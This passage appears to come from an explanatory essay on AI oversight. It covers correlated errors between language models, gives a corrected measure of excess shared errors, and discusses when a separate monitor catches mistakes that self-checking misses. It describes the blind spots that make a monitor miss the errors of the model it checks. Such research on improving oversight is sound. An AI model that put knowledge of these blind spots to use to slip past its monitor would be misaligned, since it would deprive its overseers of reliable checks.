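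*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection. That pair was an extreme case, but more accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A stronger monitor may therefore make fewer errors than a weaker one, but those errors may be more likely to match the errors of the model it monitors.

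Raw agreement exaggerates the problem, because one tempting wrong option can attract models that have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in 38 models and ten sets of questions. Take all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, and let A be the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If their error rates are p and q, and h is the chance that two wrong answers from other models match, the share expected by chance is

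A₀ = h × pq / (p + q − pq),

and the excess agreement is

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose both models are wrong 20% of the time and h is 0.5. Then A₀ is 0.5 × 0.04/0.36, or about 0.06. If the models give the same wrong answer in 20% of the cases, κ is about 0.15.

Tieman and Markou then compared the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They measured similarity by how much smaller two models' texts became when compressed together rather than separately, after adjusting for character frequency. The average κ fell from 0.167 in the most similar pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. It showed no such decline as the answers differed more in meaning. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that choosing a monitor less similar to the model it checks could roughly halve the excess of shared errors without removing it.

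These three studies measured models' errors in answering questions, not in checking answers. A model that would have given the same wrong answer may reject it after reading the reasoning behind it. But shared errors still matter, as they did for the ideal monitor of the moving dots.

### Which separation earns the gain

The best-supported gain comes from making checking a separate role. Many models did not go back over their work on their own, but a new prompt, a word or suitable training could make them do it. A second call offers less of this benefit to a model that already checks its work as it reasons. MetaCrit raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on TruthfulQA by 4.5 percentage points, although the model already scored 94.3%, so it had little room to improve.

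After a model checks its own work, the remaining errors are mostly ones that the check repeats, and only a separate signal can expose them. A separate monitor helps if it provides such a signal and is competent enough to use it. Another model may provide one to a degree, as may asking the same model a different question. Running a program against its tests would be more reliable, because the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

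None of these studies isolates the effect of separate weights. That would take an experiment in which two models of equal ability each check their own answers and the other's, with the same prompts and the same number of calls. The experiment would have to use the models' own errors, since a planted mistake may be as obvious to the model that supposedly wrote it as to any other.
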